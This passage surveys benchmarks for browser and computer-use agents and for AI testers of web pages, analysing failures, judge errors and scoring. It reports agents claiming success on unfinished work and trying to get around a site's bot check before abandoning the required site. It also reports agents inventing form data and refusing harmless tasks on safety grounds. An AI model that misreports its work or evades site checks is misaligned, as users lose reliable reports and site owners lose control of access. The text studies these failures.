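Of the failed runs, 55.8% ended with the agent repeating the same action. Guan and colleagues treat this repetition as a symptom, because it was about equally common whatever the original problem. For example, an agent keeps nudging a slider it cannot set, or keeps reporting that it has finished because it wrongly believes it has.

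Stronger models fail too. On a separate set of 912 new and harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 passed 65.4% using pixels, ahead of Gemini 3 Flash at 60.9%. Opus took 9.5 times as long as a person on the tasks it solved.

The scores may still understate what the models could do. The researchers did not use OpenAI's dedicated interface for operating computers, and the screenshots did not show the mouse pointer. All the models tested also predate the strongest ones of December 2026, such as GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. By August, Yutori's *Computer-use leaderboards* ranked Claude Fable 5 first on a set of desktop tasks, with 86.0%. ComponentBench is therefore better evidence of which controls are hard for agents than of how often the latest agents fail on them.

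### The same request with a different control

A researcher can find out whether an agent failed because of the control or because of the request by keeping the request and changing the control. Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues (2026) built *WebPageBench* to do this, with 152 tasks on six imitation Russian websites, including a shop, a hotel search and a rail ticket office. There are 65 original tasks and 87 variants of them, 82 of which differ from the original only in one control or, in some cases, the colour theme.

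In one task, the agent has to book a train for 4 October 2026. On the original page, the agent clicks the day in a pop-up calendar. On the variant, it types the date into the browser's own date field, in the format the field requires. The wording of the request is the same for both pages.

The scoring is also the same, because it does not depend on how the control looks. Each site logs events such as the selection of a date, and both versions of the control produce the same log entry. A task counts as solved if the log contains every entry the task requires.

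Emelyanov and colleagues define a sensitivity gap for each type of control:

gap = success rate with the original control − success rate with the variants

If an agent booked the right train in 80% of attempts with the calendar and 50% with the date field, the gap would be 30 percentage points. The researchers have not reported such gaps because their published scores combine the originals with the variants. The cause of a gap would also be somewhat uncertain, since a new control changes the number of actions and the positions of things on the screen.

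The published scores support ComponentBench's finding about views. Qwen3.8-27B solved between 73.7% and 76.3% of the tasks with harnesses that gave it the page's elements, and 48.0% with only screenshots. The harnesses differed in other ways too, so the view may not explain the whole difference.

The log can also be used to check an agent's own report. With a harness called OpenManus, GPT-5.6 Luna declared all 152 tasks finished, but according to the log it had solved only 59%. With OpenHands, another harness, the same model declared 64% finished and solved 62.5%. An agent that sets a filter but doesn't press Apply could easily report success by mistake.

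### The same control from nine sources

*A Design System for Agent-Friendly Interfaces* (Gao, 2026) compares 60 controls, each built in plain HTML and in eight common libraries, with the same task for every version of a control. A mid-sized model succeeded 91% of the time with plain HTML. With the libraries, its success rate ranged from 68.3% (MUI) to 86.7%.

Gao traces the failures to information that the page's code does not expose. Some lists of options did not exist until the user opened them, some controls did not reveal their current state, and some results appeared only in a message that soon vanished. In one experiment, correcting the controls' labels and roles raised success from 43% to 67%. Exposing the available choices and the current state as well raised it to 90%.

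For nine of the controls, Gao reports three attempts with each version. With date pickers, 23 of 27 attempts succeeded, but with sliders only 3 of 27 did. Even with the plain HTML slider, only one of three attempts succeeded. Plain HTML controls are not always the easiest for an agent. The browser's own drop-down list was among the hardest controls in ComponentBench, possibly because the browser draws the open list outside the page, where an automated screenshot may not include it.

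The look of the controls mattered much less. Gao varied colours, shapes and layouts without changing the underlying code, and an agent that read the DOM still succeeded 99.5% of the time. An agent with marked screenshots succeeded 92% of the time, compared with 94% when the controls had the browser's default style.

### Should the page change, or the agent?

A range slider that a person sets in two steps works, unlike the dead buttons that models sometimes write, but a site's owner may also want agents to be able to use it. Gao's design system, Affora, provides components and rules for making pages work for both people and agents. Its rules include giving every control a name in text and keeping choices and results on the page.

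Gao tested the rules on other people's applications, and the rules helped only where a page had the relevant problem. In one administration panel, success rose from 23% to 64% on tasks where the required item was behind a label that gave no hint of it. When the item was already visible, success went from 93% to 90%. On WebShop, a simulated store, the rules had no effect until Gao added one for a type of hidden button, which raised success from 8% to 68%.

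Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents*, rebuilt a word processor with similar aims. For example, they replaced dragging with buttons for rotating or moving a picture. With all their changes, Qwen3-VL's success rate rose from 13% to 59%. They chose tasks that depended on the changed parts, so the gain on ordinary work would probably be smaller. Most people who compared screenshots of the two versions rated them equal, but they did not use the software. Gao did not test the new pages on people.

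A more radical option is to let agents bypass the visible control. *CI4A* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) modifies Ant Design's components so that each one offers functions that agents can call. For example, an agent can set a date in one step with `setValue`, without paging through a calendar. The paper's agent completed 86.3% of 182 web tasks in an average of 4.7 steps, while the best earlier agent completed 70.3% in 10.4 steps. Only the paper's agent could use the new functions, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the interface and how much from the agent.

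Calling `setValue` would be a poor way to test a page because, like a click sent straight to an element, it could work on a control that a person cannot reach.

Site owners have good reason to add a number box beside a slider or a clear label to an icon, because these simpler changes help people who cannot use a mouse or see the screen, as well as agents. But an agent that works across the web will still encounter sites without these changes, so it has to learn to drag sliders.

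Training can improve these skills. After Bout and colleagues trained a Qwen model on their drag examples, it did better on their test than all the leading models. Pham-Dinh and colleagues trained a small model on about 3,100 short demonstrations of single skills. Its success rate on single-skill tasks rose by 24.9 points on websites it had not seen before.

The gains did not automatically carry over to complete tasks, so Pham-Dinh and colleagues had to add a planner, a second copy of the model that breaks a task into steps the trained model has practised. With the planner, success on complete tasks rose by 19.4 points on the unseen sites.

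## Completing whole tasks in a browser

*ClawBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives AI agents everyday errands on real websites, such as ordering a single Pad Thai on Uber Eats for delivery to the customer's home, with the note "no peanuts". The agent must use a dozen or so controls in the right order to enter an address, find a restaurant that delivers there, choose the dish, fill in the box for special instructions, sign in and check out. The errand can fail because of trouble with one control, or because the agent operates every control correctly but orders the wrong dish.

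### Deciding whether the job is done

How a benchmark checks an agent's work depends partly on who runs the website. Researchers who run their own copy of a site can inspect it after the agent stops. For example, a script could check for one new order with one Pad Thai and the right note, however the agent placed it. If the task produces a document, a script can check the saved file.

Neither method works on the real Uber Eats, because the researchers cannot see its database and do not want to place real orders. Instead, they can capture the last request the browser sends, or record the whole session and have a person or a model read the record.

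Benchmarks have moved from controlled pages towards live ones. Zhang and colleagues compare ClawBench with its predecessors, including these:

| Benchmark | Tasks | Websites | What the agent works on | What decides the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mind2Web | 2,350 | 137 | Recorded pages | A match with a recorded series of actions |
| WebArena | 812 | 5 | Working copies of sites | Scripts |
| VisualWebArena | 910 | 3 | Working copies of sites | Scripts |
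| Online-Mind2Web | 300 | 136 | Live sites | People and a model |
| ClawBench | 153 | 144 | Live sites | A model that reads the record |

Mind2Web could mark a correct agent wrong for taking a different route from the recorded one. WebArena avoided this by giving agents working sites and checking the page address and page elements they ended on. VisualWebArena kept the method and added tasks that depend on how the page looks. The researchers host these sites themselves, so the sites stay the same between tests but lack the redesigns and bot checks of the real web.

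Online-Mind2Web went back to real sites, though its tasks mostly ask the agent to find information and not to submit any.

Scores on the older benchmarks are now high. According to Neurohive's *ClawBench*, Claude Sonnet 4.6, a model from early 2026, scored 66.4% on WebArena-Verified, a revised version of WebArena. Princeton University's leaderboard for *Online Mind2Web* has stopped adding new models while its team works on measuring how reliable agents are. By December 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) described other public browser benchmarks as close to saturation for the leading models.

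### Office work from screenshots alone

Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, set out to build its own benchmark but published its findings instead, because the best models scored too high for the test to rank them.

The study has 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint. The agent gets a short brief and some files in a real folder on OneDrive, Microsoft's online storage. It sees only screenshots, with no accessibility tree or text extracted from the document, and it acts by clicking at coordinates and pressing keys. Office draws much of its interface on a canvas, so the page's code would not show a spreadsheet's contents anyway. Most tasks allow 120 turns, and all have a two-hour limit.

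A script then opens the saved file and checks it item by item, allowing partial credit. In the company's example, a spreadsheet of supplies for May and June is missing the June total. The agent clicks the empty cell, types 200, presses Enter and finishes. The script checks that cell C5 shows 200 and that the other cells have not changed.

These are the average scores of the top four models, each at its highest reasoning setting:

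| Model | All 52 tasks | Without the two line-following tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 98% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 98% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.1 Terra | 98% | 99.6% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 97% | 99.5% |

Most of the lost points come from two tasks in which the agent must follow a drawn line. Claude Opus 5.5 lost points only on these tasks, so it must have lost roughly half the points available on them.

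Most of the mistakes were in reading the screen. These errors caused between 48% and 100% of the points lost by each of the seven models the company audited. Terra, Opus 5.5, Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon lost no points to errors in clicking, typing or saving. The older models in ComponentBench often could not hit or drag the right spot, so aiming has probably improved a great deal, although the two studies use different controls.

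Second attempts fix only some of these errors. For four of the models, 29% to 54% of the losses were on items that the model got wrong every time.

The company tried to make the tasks harder by revising them until a model failed, removing shortcuts, and expanding the parts that had caused failures. None of this produced fair tasks that separated the top models by their skill with a browser.

It also ran the same tasks without a browser. The models got the same briefs and files, but worked by running code and viewing images. The top models scored 2 to 3 points higher this way and cost much less. An attempt by Terra cost $0.087 with code and $0.17 in the browser, and an attempt by Opus 5.5 cost $0.94 with code and $2.90 in the browser. On a set of 25 longer banking tasks, code tools cut Terra's costs by about 80%.

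Someone who has the files can make the same spreadsheet faster without a browser. An agent needs the browser when a site offers no other means of access, as with most shops and booking services. The word "solved" in the study's title applies to the conditions of the test, which were well-known software, an account that was already open, and a result that a script could check.

### When the agent reports that it has finished

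Artificial Analysis told its agents to finish once they believed the work was complete. Of the finished attempts, 400 lost points, and in 349 of those (87%) the agent reported the work as done without mentioning any limitation.

This may be an honest mistake. An agent that misreads 130 as 180 and types the resulting total has no sign that it is wrong, and the file looks finished. Some of the attempts also lost only a few points. But someone who receives the file learns very little from the report that comes with it.

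Suppose an agent does half of its tasks perfectly and reports all of those as done, along with 87% of the flawed ones. Out of 100 tasks, it would report about 94 as done, and 50 of those would be right. So 53% of the tasks it reported as done would be right, compared with 50% of all its tasks.

A benchmark that scored agents by their own reports would therefore mostly measure how readily they claim success. GPT-5.6 Luna's overconfident reports on WebPageBench also suggest this.

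In one ClawBench task, Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to order a Big Mac and McNuggets on DoorDash. It found the restaurant, switched to the lunch menu, put the food in the cart, noted that both items were correct, and reached the checkout. But the request that its browser sent lacked the cart's identification number, and the agent never completed the checkout. Only the record of network traffic showed that no order existed.

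### Everyday errands on live sites

ClawBench's tasks involve submitting something, such as an order, a booking, a job application or a review. The speaker in a talk published by AI Engineer (2025) explained that tasks like these are harder than looking things up because they take more steps, usually require signing in, and can trigger a bot check when the agent starts to enter information.

Zhang and colleagues tested agents on real sites without real consequences. A person first completed each task and noted the final request, the one that would place the order or send the application. When an agent's browser sends a matching request, the software saves a copy and blocks the original before it reaches the site. Earlier requests go through as normal. The software also records video, screenshots, network traffic, the agent's messages, and every click and keystroke.

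Claude Sonnet 4.6 then compares the agent's record with the person's and gives a pass or a fail. The agent passes the Pad Thai task only if it reached the last step of the checkout with exactly one dish, the right address and the note about peanuts.

In the April 2026 paper, Claude Sonnet 4.6 did best of the eight models, solving 33.3% of the 153 tasks. Qwen 3.5 followed with 26.1%, and GPT-5.4 solved 6.5%. Sixty-eight of the tasks were not solved by any model.

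All eight models ran in OpenClaw, an open-source harness. The project's own page, TIGER-AI-Lab's *ClawBench*, also gives results from May 2026 for the same tasks in another harness, Hermes:

| Model | OpenClaw | Hermes |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | not tested | 61.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 33.3% | 56.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.3% | 30.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 6.5% | 25.5% |

The page's introduction still gives 33.3% as the top score, but its table contradicts this. Claude Opus 4.6 with Hermes solved 94 tasks. In the paper, only 85 tasks had been solved by at least one model, so at least nine of the "unsolved" tasks were possible for models of that generation.

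TIGER-AI-Lab has since added 130 newer tasks, scored in two stages. A program checks whether the final request went to the right address, and then a model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, judges whether the request's contents match the instruction. Claude Opus 4.7, which ranked first, sent its final request to the right address on 54.6% of the tasks. It passed 44.6% of the tasks when the judge counted unclear cases as correct and 24.6% when the judge counted them as wrong, so 26 of its 58 passes depended on that choice.

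### What stopped the agents

Zhang and colleagues read the records of 26 runs that Claude Sonnet 4.6 had failed in OpenClaw, and labelled each with one or more causes:

| Cause | Runs |
|---|---|
| A bot check blocked the agent | 8 |
| The agent stopped before submitting | 7 |
| It got stuck at login or sign-up | 5 |
| It chose the wrong version of a product | 4 |
| It repeated itself on a page that kept changing | 3 |
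| It invented information for a form | 2 |

The first and third causes keep the agent out of the site or the part of it that it needs. *BrowserArena* (Anupam, Brown and colleagues, 2025) also found that CAPTCHAs, the puzzles meant to tell people from programs, and pop-up banners were among the most consistent causes of failure on live sites.

On the property site Zillow, the agent GLM-5 had to press and hold a button to prove that it was human. It recognized the check, tried several ways around it, then gave up and went to a different rental site. This broke the instruction to use Zillow, and the agent submitted nothing on the other site either.

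Some models fail in a stranger way, by stopping before the last step. On the cosmetics shop Soko Glam, Claude Sonnet 4.6 chose a cleanser and a serum, opened the checkout, filled in the email address and name, and stopped in the middle of typing the street. Six of the eight models often reached the final confirmation but did not press the button. IT Brief UK reported a similar result from the firm Decodo's test of commercial browser agents, in which purchases scored lowest of any category, at 0.43 out of 2.

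Some of this may be caution, since Zhang and colleagues also saw models refuse harmless tasks on safety grounds. A user who asks for a pair of shoes may well want the agent to check before paying, and IT Brief UK noted that some tools able to pay had no documented stopping point before an irreversible action. ClawBench's instructions explicitly require the agent to complete the purchase, so an agent that stops before paying fails the task. Training an agent to raise its ClawBench score could make it worse at judging when to ask the user.

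GPT-5.4's low score had a simpler cause. It ended 85 of its 153 runs by itself, and its median run contained four browser actions.

The main finding of WebRetriever, a benchmark with 1,550 tasks on 800 live sites, was that an agent's success at navigation did not reliably predict whether it completed the task (cited in *WebFovea*, 2026).

### How 98% and 33% can both be right

Several differences between the studies explain most of the gap between the headline results "solved" and "one in three."

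The office study gave its agents their files in a folder, and Microsoft's software did not require them to prove they were human. In ClawBench, sites often blocked agents, and an agent had to register with an invented identity and a new email address.

The scores also treat partly completed tasks differently. Artificial Analysis gives partial credit, and ClawBench gives none. If a task has ten independent items and an agent gets each one right 98% of the time, its average score is 98% with partial credit and 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%, if all ten must be right.

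The models also differ in age. The office study used the best models of December 2026, while the newest in ClawBench's published tables, Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, are from the first half of that year.

The harness also matters, probably more than Zhang and colleagues allowed. They contrasted Claude Sonnet 4.6's 33.3% with its much better results on older benchmarks, and concluded that skill on those benchmarks does not carry over to live sites. But the same model scored 56.9% with the Hermes harness, which closes more than two thirds of the gap between 33.3% and its 66.4% on WebArena-Verified. The remaining gap of roughly ten points could come from the live sites, the harder kind of task or the stricter marking.

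Nobody has run the same model and harness on both the office tasks and ClawBench, so we can't tell how much each difference contributes. The best interpretation is that the leading agents can now see and operate an ordinary page very well, but still fail many errands on the open web for reasons that have little to do with seeing or clicking.

### Faults in the tests

A live site can change its layout between two runs of the same task, show different versions to different visitors, or be unavailable in some countries. Zhang and colleagues accept that nobody can repeat their results exactly, and publish the full records so that others can check each verdict. TIGER-AI-Lab reports that two independent runs of one model on the newer tasks agreed to within two percentage points. That suggests chance has little effect on the scores, but it doesn't measure the effect of later changes to a site, such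 as a redesigned checkout.

ClawBench requires agents to attempt any CAPTCHA they meet and counts a failure against them, even though a site that blocks an automated browser is working as its owner intended. That is fair for testing whether an agent can order dinner today. But as a measure of how well a model uses web pages, the score is also affected by the policies of 144 companies.

Some of the answer keys are also questionable, as the task list on Hugging Face, a site for sharing data and models, shows:

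- **Different wording.** The DoorDash task in the list asks for two 10-piece boxes of McNuggets. The paper's account of the failed run gives the task as one 20-piece box, which is what the agent put in the cart. The paper nevertheless counts the run among those with the wrong product. The agent failed anyway, because it placed no order.
- **A key that comes too early.** One task asks for a Trello board with three lists and five cards. Its key is the request that creates a board, and the software stops the agent as soon as it sees that request. A run would normally end before the agent could add a single card.
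- **A site that has moved.** Zhang and colleagues mention an agent that drifted from the job site Hired to another one, LHH. The key for the Hired task expects a request to a server of Adecco, the staffing group that owns LHH, so the agent may have been in the right place.

Many shopping tasks have only a placeholder key, which can never match, because the invented customer has no valid credit card. The verdict on those tasks depends on the model that reads the record. The eight models in the paper passed about 215 runs in total, but the software captured a final request in only 111 runs, so at least about 104 passes had no captured request.

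A captured request can also be misleading. Claude Sonnet 4.6 stopped halfway through entering the address on Soko Glam, but the shop's page had already sent a request of the expected kind, with the address, city and phone number empty. A check on the request alone would have passed this attempt.

The judging model makes mistakes. It passed a run on the charity site Make-A-Wish in which the agent had made up a phone number. Zhang and colleagues had a person review all 153 runs for two of the models. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, the person and the judge agreed on 93.5% of the runs, and the totals imply that there were 47 runs that both passed.

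For GPT-5.4, the judge and the person agreed on 85% of runs, but only on failures. The judge passed 10 runs and the person passed 13, with none in common, so they disagreed on 23. Two judges who passed 10 and 13 runs at random would have agreed about 86% of the time. GPT-5.4's overall score may still be roughly right, but the judge's list of which tasks it solved is of very little use.

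## Whether AI testers can find the faults

Suppose an agent judge opens the cart drawer and presses Remove, and the item stays in the list. The page may be broken, perhaps because the invisible layer intercepted the click, or the agent may have clicked 20 pixels too low. The next screenshot looks the same either way, so the agent has to work out which happened before it can give a verdict. This attribution problem can cause wrong passes as well as wrong fails, because an agent that blames its own click, or finds a harmless explanation for what it saw, will pass a broken page.

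In *WebTestPilot*, Teoh, Lin and colleagues (2026) describe the difficulty as telling a real bug from a hallucination, a claim by the model with no basis in the page. They showed five models the same screenshot of a shopping cart, ten times each, and asked whether the cart contained only one item. The models gave seven different answers.

According to *GUITester* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026), agents that have learned to complete tasks have a further handicap because they treat a fault as an obstacle to get around. In one to-do app, the "Clear Completed" button leaves the completed tasks in place. Some agents look for another way to delete the tasks and never mention the button, while others conclude that their click missed.

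Gao and colleagues collected 26 real faults from 12 Android apps and wrote 143 tasks that lead an agent to them. The best existing agent reported the fault in 16.7% of tasks on a single attempt. Their own system uses one model only to detect that something unexpected has happened and stop the agent from moving on. A second model then uses the screenshots, marked with the position of each click, to determine whether the click or the app was at fault. With the same agent doing the clicking, this system reported the fault in 28.1% of tasks.

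### Building a list of true bugs

To measure how well an AI tester finds faults, researchers need applications whose faults are already known. Hong and colleagues built CATTest, published in August 2026, from 102 web applications, including shops, games and 3D displays, that Claude Code wrote with Claude Opus 4.6. They made their requests so demanding that the coding agent made mistakes on its own, and they planted no faults. They did this instead of using a weaker agent, which would have left cruder faults that any tester could see.

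They compiled the list of bugs in rounds:

1. People use each application and write down what seems wrong.
2. An annotator tries to reproduce each fault by hand. Claude Code and a person then check whether the source code is really defective.
3. The team rewrites ambiguous wording in the request and the documentation, and repairs faults too slight to judge, such as an offset of a few pixels.
4. Eight AI models test the applications, and any new reports go back to step 2.

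The rounds end when every new report is either false or a duplicate. The final list has 190 bugs in 79 of the applications, and the other 23 have none. The models found many bugs that the people had missed, so even careful human testing doesn't produce a complete list. The eight models that helped compile the list were later tested on it, which may have raised their scores slightly. The list leaves out any bug that nobody noticed, so every tester's score is probably too high.

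### Why no model reached 43

The tester receives the running application, a guide to its features and up to 250 turns. It writes Playwright scripts, gets a screenshot after each turn, and finishes with a verdict and a list of bugs. Another model matches that list against the true one, and two scores follow for each application:

*R* = known bugs found / all known bugs

*P* = reports that match a known bug / all reports

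If an application has three bugs and the tester reports four, two of which match, *R* is 67% and *P* is 50%. On an application with no known bugs, an empty list scores 100% on both measures, and reporting any bug scores 0. The benchmark averages each score over the 102 applications.

| Model | *R* | *P* | Faulty applications it failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 42.6 | 38.3 | 93.7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 39.4 | 46.9 | 86.1% |
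| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 37.7 | 41.1 | 98.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 36.5 | 48.6 | 82.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.6 | 22.4 | 93.7% |

Claude Opus 4.7 had the highest *R* of the 17 models. The scores in the last column look far better than the others because a tester can fail a faulty application for the wrong reason. GPT-5.4 failed almost all the faulty applications but found few of their bugs. Since 77% of the applications are faulty, a tester that failed every application would give the right verdict 77% of the time, compared with 83% for Opus 4.7.

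The clean applications also make *R* harder to interpret. A tester that never reported a bug would earn full marks on all 23 clean applications and score about 22.5 overall. Five of the 17 models scored lower. The published figures imply that Opus 4.7 reported bugs in 12 of the clean applications and found about 41% of the known bugs in the faulty ones.

Hong and colleagues also had Opus 4.7 review the code without opening a browser. Its *R* fell only to 35.9, but its *P* fell to 10.6, so roughly nine in ten of its reports matched nothing on the list. When it could use only a mouse and keyboard, it scored 32.9 on *R* and 27.8 on *P*. Reading the code can therefore suggest many of the real faults, but the tester needs the running page to rule out false ones.

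Opus 4.7 also did much better with the guide to the application's features, averaging 40.6 on *R* over five runs with it and scoring 27.2 in one run without it.

### The countdown clock

One of the applications is a countdown timer styled like a flip clock, where each card should show a single digit. A missing CSS rule makes each card show two digits, one on top of the other, and the fault is easy to see in the screenshots.

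Opus 4.7 moved the timer forward, read the text of the cards, and counted eight digit fragments where the design allows four. It decided that it had read the cards mid-flip. To confirm this, it ran a script to check for the flip animation, and the script detected one. It then passed the page without reporting any bugs.

The script could not show whether the clock was broken, because the cards flip on a broken clock as well as on a working one. Counting the fragments again between flips would have settled it. The fault was in the layout, but the tester blamed it on the page's motion. Hong and colleagues call this failure mirage reasoning, and they attribute it to a preference for a fluent explanation over the visible evidence.

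Testers also report bugs that aren't there. On a gardening shop with no known bugs, Opus 4.7 reported that the cart still showed seven items after an order, even though the documentation didn't say when the cart should empty and the agent saw it empty after one more click. It reported two more bugs that also relied on invented requirements. A benchmark that counts unstated expectations might have accepted some of these reports.

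Other bugs go unnoticed because the tester never makes the gesture that reveals them. In a diagram editor, a box keeps following the pointer if the user drops it over the side panel. Opus 4.7 missed this bug because it made only four real drags, all inside the canvas. A single click also failed to select the box. Opus 4.7 mistook this for a fault in "Delete Node", which worked.

### Testing with and without a checklist

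Many agent judges work from a checklist. *WebTestBench* (Kong, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a checklist helps, using 100 applications generated with Lovable, an AI tool for building websites. Annotators wrote 1,750 checks for the applications and carried out each one by hand, and 448 failed. The faults arose naturally, but the annotators kept adding features to an application until it had enough faults, so the failure rate doesn't indicate how often ordinary AI-written pages fail.

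The checks come in four kinds. Functionality checks cover the main tasks, such as creating a project. Constraint checks cover rules that should block an invalid action, such as booking a meeting room that is already taken. Interaction checks cover feedback, such as a message confirming a booking. Content checks cover whether the text and pictures suit the site.

The tester normally gets only the original request, from which it writes its own checklist of up to 20 items. In a separate experiment, it received the annotators' checklist. GPT-5.1 found the largest share of faults in both settings:

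| Kind of check | Checks | Real faults | Found with its own checklist | Found with the human checklist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Functionality | 854 | 201 | 42.1% | 54.8% |
| Constraint | 398 | 128 | 27.5% | 76.5% |
| Interaction | 247 | 71 | 23.5% | 65.7% |
| Content | 251 | 48 | 16.7% | 46.2% |
| All | 1,750 | 448 | 33.3% | 63.4% |

The gain was largest for constraint faults. A double booking is easy to recognise once a tester tries to make one, but GPT-5.1's own checklists covered only about half of the constraint checks. Content faults were the hardest to find with either list.

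With the human checklist, GPT-5.1 was right about only 47% of the checks it marked as failed. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was more cautious, and it found 47.4% of the faults and was right about 61% of the checks it marked as failed. Kong and colleagues found that testers often mistook a slow update for a failure and tended to pass a check when they saw no clear evidence either way. These models date from late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

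The form of the instructions also matters. In *WebRISE*'s planted-defect test, a graph of states exposed more faults than a checklist did. Teoh and colleagues go further by leaving the final comparison to code. Their tester, WebTestPilot, follows a written requirement and turns what is on the screen into structured data, such as a list of cart items with prices. It then writes an assertion, for instance that the new subtotal equals the old one plus the price of the added product.

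WebTestPilot found 96% of 100 bugs planted in four open-source applications, and 96% of its reports were correct. PinATA, an earlier tester that kept its notes in free text, found 69% of the bugs, and only 26% of its reports were correct. This test is easier than CATTest because each requirement leads the tester along a path that contains a single bug. It also excludes faults that affect only the layout.

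### Planted faults in working applications

*GUITAR-Bench* (November 2026) gives the tester no requirements. Wang, Li and colleagues planted 95 faults in 20 web applications, half of them real open-source projects and half imitations of products such as Gmail. To make the faults realistic, they had a model extract 26 recurring patterns from real bug fixes and adapt them to the new applications. Software replayed each fault on a clean copy and a faulty copy, and people then checked the results.

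The agent sees only screenshots. It has 300 actions to explore an application and report anything wrong. The table gives the percentage of faults found by Claude Opus 5.5 in two harnesses, and the average for five other models in the simple one:

| Planted fault | Number | Opus 5.5 in Claude Code | Opus 5.5, simple harness | Five other models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong layout | 22 | 90.9 | 45.5 | 19.1 |
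| Wrong content on display | 17 | 76.5 | 52.9 | 14.1 |
| Control does nothing | 19 | 63.2 | 57.9 | 22.1 |
| Control has the wrong result | 31 | 64.5 | 25.8 | 16.8 |
| Control leads to the wrong place | 6 | 66.7 | 33.3 | 23.3 |
| All | 95 | 72.6 | 42.1 | 18.3 |

The harness made a large difference for Opus 5.5 but little difference for two smaller models that Wang and colleagues also ran in Claude Code.

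Agents usually reached the right part of the application. In Claude Code, Opus 5.5 reached all but five of the 95 faults. It reached 11 without triggering them and triggered another 10 without recognising that anything was wrong. In the simple harness, it triggered 65 faults and reported 40.

AI testers sometimes trigger a fault and fail to recognize it. One agent clicked on a contact called Alex John, landed in Taylor's conversation, and typed "Hello Taylor!" Another entered 421 into a Roman numeral converter, got CDXX, which is 420, and reported that the tool worked normally. When a dialog failed to close after creating an item, an agent treated this as a design choice meant for creating several items in a row.

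Eight of the faults are visible only on a different screen from the action that causes them. On an imitation cloud-storage console, for example, a new storage folder appears correctly in the list, but the log on the home page gives it the wrong name. Opus 5.5 in Claude Code found four of these eight faults and 65 of the other 87. The sample is small, but every other agent except one also did worse on these eight than on the rest. The exception found two of the eight.

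Of the reports from Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, 31% matched a planted fault. Many of the rest were also correct, because the applications had unplanted bugs too. Wang and colleagues examined 20 unmatched reports and found that 11 described real faults. This suggests that about two thirds of all its reports were correct, though the true share could be from about half to four fifths.

### Which kinds of fault testers miss most

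The best tester, Opus 5.5 in Claude Code, missed 20 of the 56 interaction faults, which involve operating something, but only 2 of the 22 display faults, which involve layout. Wang and colleagues say that faults visible on arrival are generally easier to find, and this holds for Opus 5.5 in both harnesses. It doesn't hold for the five other models in the table, which found 17% of the display faults and 19% of the interaction faults. A benchmark that uses a weak model as its judge should therefore not assume that the judge will notice even a broken layout.

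The layout figures also come from a single desktop-sized window, so they do not cover faults that appear only on a phone, such as the cart drawer's cut-off total. WebTestBench's instructions forbid the tester to use screenshots, which makes it hard to find layout faults of any kind.

AI testers probably miss motion failures more than any other kind, but none of these benchmarks measures this. GUITAR-Bench has no category for motion. WebTestBench leaves out games because their events happen too fast for agents to follow, and its interaction checks mostly cover feedback such as hover effects and messages. CATTest includes games, but the tester keeps only its latest screenshot, taken a tenth of a second after its actions finish, so it could not tell whether a drawer had slid or jumped.

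Scripts can get around some of this. In one CATTest game, a boss appears after two minutes. GPT-5.5 rewrote the page so it could set the game's clock, jumped to the boss, defeated it, and found that the boss's bullets stayed on the screen into the next round. This shortcut tests a game's rules but not its speed, as do the rare states that WebGameBench's judge sets up.

### How far the errors move a score

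A judge's mistakes push a score in both directions. Missed faults raise the pass rate, and false alarms lower it. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard equation. If the judge passes a share *a* of the checks that really work and catches a share *b* of those that don't, and the true pass rate is *t*, then

measured pass rate = *a* × *t* + (1 − *b*) × (1 − *t*)

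The second term is the contribution of missed faults, so it is largest when the pages are poor. In WebTestBench, 74% of the checks actually pass. With the same human checklist and applications, GPT-5.1 would have reported a pass rate of about 66% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 80%. These estimates are based on the faults each model found and the share of its failing verdicts that were right. They are rough because the published figures are averages over applications.

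An audit of WebGen-Bench's agent judge was more reassuring. *TeleGen* (2026), which presents a system for generating web applications, reports that a person reviewed 30 of the judge's passes and 30 of its fails without knowing the verdicts, and agreed with 28 of the passes and 26 of the fails. Applied to all 647 test cases, those rates would change the pass rate only from 76% to 74%, because the two kinds of error nearly cancelled out. The sample is small, so the true pass rate could be several points higher or lower. The reviewer worked from the records of the judge's runs, so the audit could not reveal faults that the judge never encountered.

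The audit implies a judge that passes about 95% of working checks and catches about 80% of faulty ones. GPT-5.1's results on WebTestBench imply about 75% and 63%. Here is what each would report, in per cent:

| True pass rate | Judge like WebGen-Bench's | Judge like GPT-5.1 on WebTestBench |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 42.5 | 48.4 |
| 75 | 76.3 | 65.5 |
| 90 | 87.5 | 71.2 |

Both judges score poor pages too high and good pages too low, which narrows the gaps between models. A true gap of 60 points shrinks to 45 with the better judge and to 23 with the worse one. The ranking of the models stays the same as long as the judge makes the same errors on all of them. Close agreement with human votes, such as the 85.3% that Liu and colleagues found for WebCraftBench, supports the ranking but does not show how many faults the tester missed, since voters miss faults too.

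*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends having people label a sample of cases, estimating the judge's error rates from it, and using those rates to calculate the true pass rate. This correction works only if the error rates stay the same from one model to the next, and they may not. *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (2026) compared AI judges' verdicts with test results on code patches from 35 versions of a coding agent. On the same tasks, the judges wrongly accepted failed patches 21 to 26 percentage points more often when the patches came from the stronger half of the versions. Nobody has run that comparison on web pages. If stronger models also leave subtler faults in their pages, a correction based on a weak model's pages would leave a strong model's score too high.

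## What changes when a coding agent can see its own page

A coding agent that opened the cart drawer at phone width could see the price run off the screen and fix it before any shopper used the page. Many agents can now check their pages by taking screenshots, recording a video or using the page through a browser tool. But this helps only if the agent decides to look, notices the fault, knows what the page should have done, and fixes the fault without breaking something else.

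### Codex and the animated pages

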